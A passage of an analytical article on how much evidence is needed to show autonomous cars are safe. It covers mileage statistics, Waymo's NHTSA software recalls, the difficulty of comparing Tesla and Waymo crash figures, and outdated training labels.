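Miles also serve as evidence that a finished system is safe. Here a simple calculation shows how many are necessary. Suppose fatal events happen independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a tester needs so many event-free miles that a car with rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

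e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

About 1.2 people died per 100 million miles on American roads in 2024. The rule gives 3/(1.2 × 10^−8), or 250 million, as the number of miles needed without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million. Waymo's 200 million miles would have been too few even with no deaths. Tesla's count of Robotaxi miles without a monitor in the car passed 6 million in late November 2026. Having no deaths over that distance would show only that the death rate is below 50 per 100 million miles, about 40 times the American average.

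The 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, made this calculation well known. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 death rate and arrived at 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, and therefore about 8.8 billion miles. Musk's figure of 10 billion is similar, but it is for training a system, while RAND's is for testing one that drives alone. Miles driven under human supervision can't replace the test miles, because the human may have prevented crashes that the test is supposed to count.

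The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. A company driving a hypothetical 4 million miles a week would need more than a year to reach 250 million miles, and it would probably change its software many times in that time. Companies therefore usually report injuries or airbag deployments, which are common enough to measure sooner. They also rely on simulation, which can cover billions of miles but tests the car only against the simulator's model of the world.

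### Restricting where the car may drive

A company can also make the task smaller by limiting the conditions its cars drive in, much as the aircraft table covers only intruders within a fixed range. If a robotaxi service avoids 10 of the 30 conditions in the example above, the number of possible groups of four falls by more than four fifths, from 27,405 to 4,845.

Both large American robotaxi services restrict where they drive. Tesla's covers parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads and rarely on highways. Outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law requires a safety driver, it ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in September 2026. Waymo maps its areas in detail before it carries passengers there. Customers' Teslas will at first drive unsupervised only inside the Robotaxi zones, so Tesla's plan also depends on a restricted area, even though its training data comes from almost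 everywhere.

A restriction works only for conditions the operator can exclude. A service can avoid snow by operating in Miami, and it can stay off the highway. But water on the road, roadworks and crashes appear inside the permitted area without notice, so the car has to recognise them.

### Three recalls

Waymo's recalls show how this can fail. In the United States, a manufacturer must file a recall for a software safety defect even if an update can fix it. Waymo has filed at least three such recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

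The first concerned school buses. In September 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop sign was still out. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version replaced it on 5 November. The dates suggest that an update introduced the fault, in which case the miles driven on earlier versions were no evidence about the new one. A lack of examples is an unlikely explanation, because school buses aren't rare.

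The second concerned floods. Waymo reported in May 2026 that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that they couldn't safely cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the cars slowed because they had detected the water, so recognising the flood wasn't the main problem. Three months earlier, Waymo had included a flooded residential street with floating furniture among its simulated scenes. Simulating one kind of flood evidently didn't ensure the right response to floods at higher speed, although Waymo hadn't published any driving results from that simulation. As a temporary remedy while it worked on the software, Waymo restricted the inputs by tightening the weather limits on its service and updating its maps, which NHTSA (2026) says had reached all the affected cars by 20 April.

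The third recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The car might fail to recognise the zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard. In the second case, the program may handle a closed lane or a hazard correctly on its own but choose wrongly when the two occur together. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

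These recalls show that more than 100 million driverless miles, detailed maps and a large simulation programme still left gaps in how Waymo's cars handled situations that most drivers would recognise. The recalls don't show that the cars are less safe than human drivers.

### Why the safety records are hard to compare

Companies publish figures that seem to answer the question of safety directly, but each one counts different events under different conditions.

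| Record | Miles | Who could intervene | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla customers using FSD in North America | about 4.4 billion | the driver | 830 major collisions, one per 5.3 million miles |
| Tesla robotaxis in Austin, to February 2026 | about 800,000 | usually a safety monitor | 14 crashes, one per 57,000 miles |
| Waymo | 127 million | nobody in the car | 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers |

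The first row comes from Tesla's own data, reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The other two come from Electrek, which often criticises Tesla. The Waymo result is also a company claim.

Tesla's two rows differ by a factor of more than 90, but they can't be compared. The first counts only major collisions and includes a lot of highway driving. The second counts every crash Tesla had to report to NHTSA, including minor ones, and covers driving in only one city.

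Tesla compares its 5.3 million miles with a US average of one major collision per 660,000 miles. It calculated that average by dividing all the miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one had to be towed, including vehicles that were driven away. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman dismisses Tesla's report as marketing and objects that the average also reflects cars more than 12 years old, which lack many modern safety features.

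Tesla considers the comparison with its own cars driven by hand to be the fairest, and it removes the difference in vehicles. But drivers choose when to turn FSD on and can take over when driving gets difficult. If they prevent a crash, the miles still count in favour of the system. The figure therefore measures the safety of a person and a program together, which is useful to someone deciding whether to buy FSD but is weak evidence of how the program would do alone.

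Electrek puts the robotaxis' crash rate at about four times the human rate in similar urban conditions, but doesn't say which human crashes it includes. Tesla's page cites an NHTSA estimate that people don't report 60% of crashes with only property damage to the police. If the human rate covers only reported crashes of this kind, adding the unreported ones would multiply it by 2.5, and the robotaxis' rate would be 1.6 times the human rate instead of four. The robotaxis' rate is also based on only 14 crashes, so by chance the true rate could be anywhere from just over half to 1.7 times the measured one.

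Tesla's more recent claims are no easier to check. *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (Teslarati, 2026) reports Tesla's statement that its driverless trips had covered 380,000 miles by July without a "notable" incident. By the 3/r rule, that shows only that such incidents happen less than about once in 127,000 miles, whatever Tesla counts as notable. In December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it's unclear whether this includes supervised miles. It probably does, because the count of miles without a monitor had only just passed 6 million eight days earlier, and the fleet of about 1,300 cars would have had to average more than 380 miles per car per day to bring that count to 10 million.

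Waymo's record is stronger evidence about a program driving alone, because nobody in the car could correct its mistakes. It still applies only to the cities, roads and weather in which Waymo chose to operate, and the comparison with human drivers depends on how well their driving conditions match Waymo's.

### Labels that go out of date

The right action on a particular stretch of road can change overnight, unlike the sum of 7 and 8. A freeway lane that was open in every recording may be closed this evening. In September 2023 Wales lowered the usual speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles an hour, so earlier recordings of drivers keeping to the old limit became examples of speeding. Waymo continuously updates its maps for this reason and treats them as one source of information among several, so that the car can still obey a temporary stop sign that isn't on the map.

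Some expired labels are easy to repair. If a speed limit changes, a program can find the old recordings and correct the target speed in all of them. Waymo already uses automatic labelling in its training. Changes in other people's behaviour are harder to correct for. If drivers learn that robotaxis always give way, they may start to cut in front of them more often. Recordings from before that change can't show how drivers would react now, and relabelling them can't add that information.

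Expiry limits how complete a collection can become. Suppose a fleet records 16 billion miles a year, roughly Tesla's pace in November 2026, and a fifth of the stored miles go out of date each year. The useful stock stops growing at 16/0.2 = 80 billion miles, when the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. In the example with 30 conditions, 80 billion miles would include about 8% of the groups of four. The true rate of expiry is unknown and surely differs between kinds of label. A rule such as stopping for a child in the road doesn't expire, and a system that has learned it can apply it on a newly opened street.
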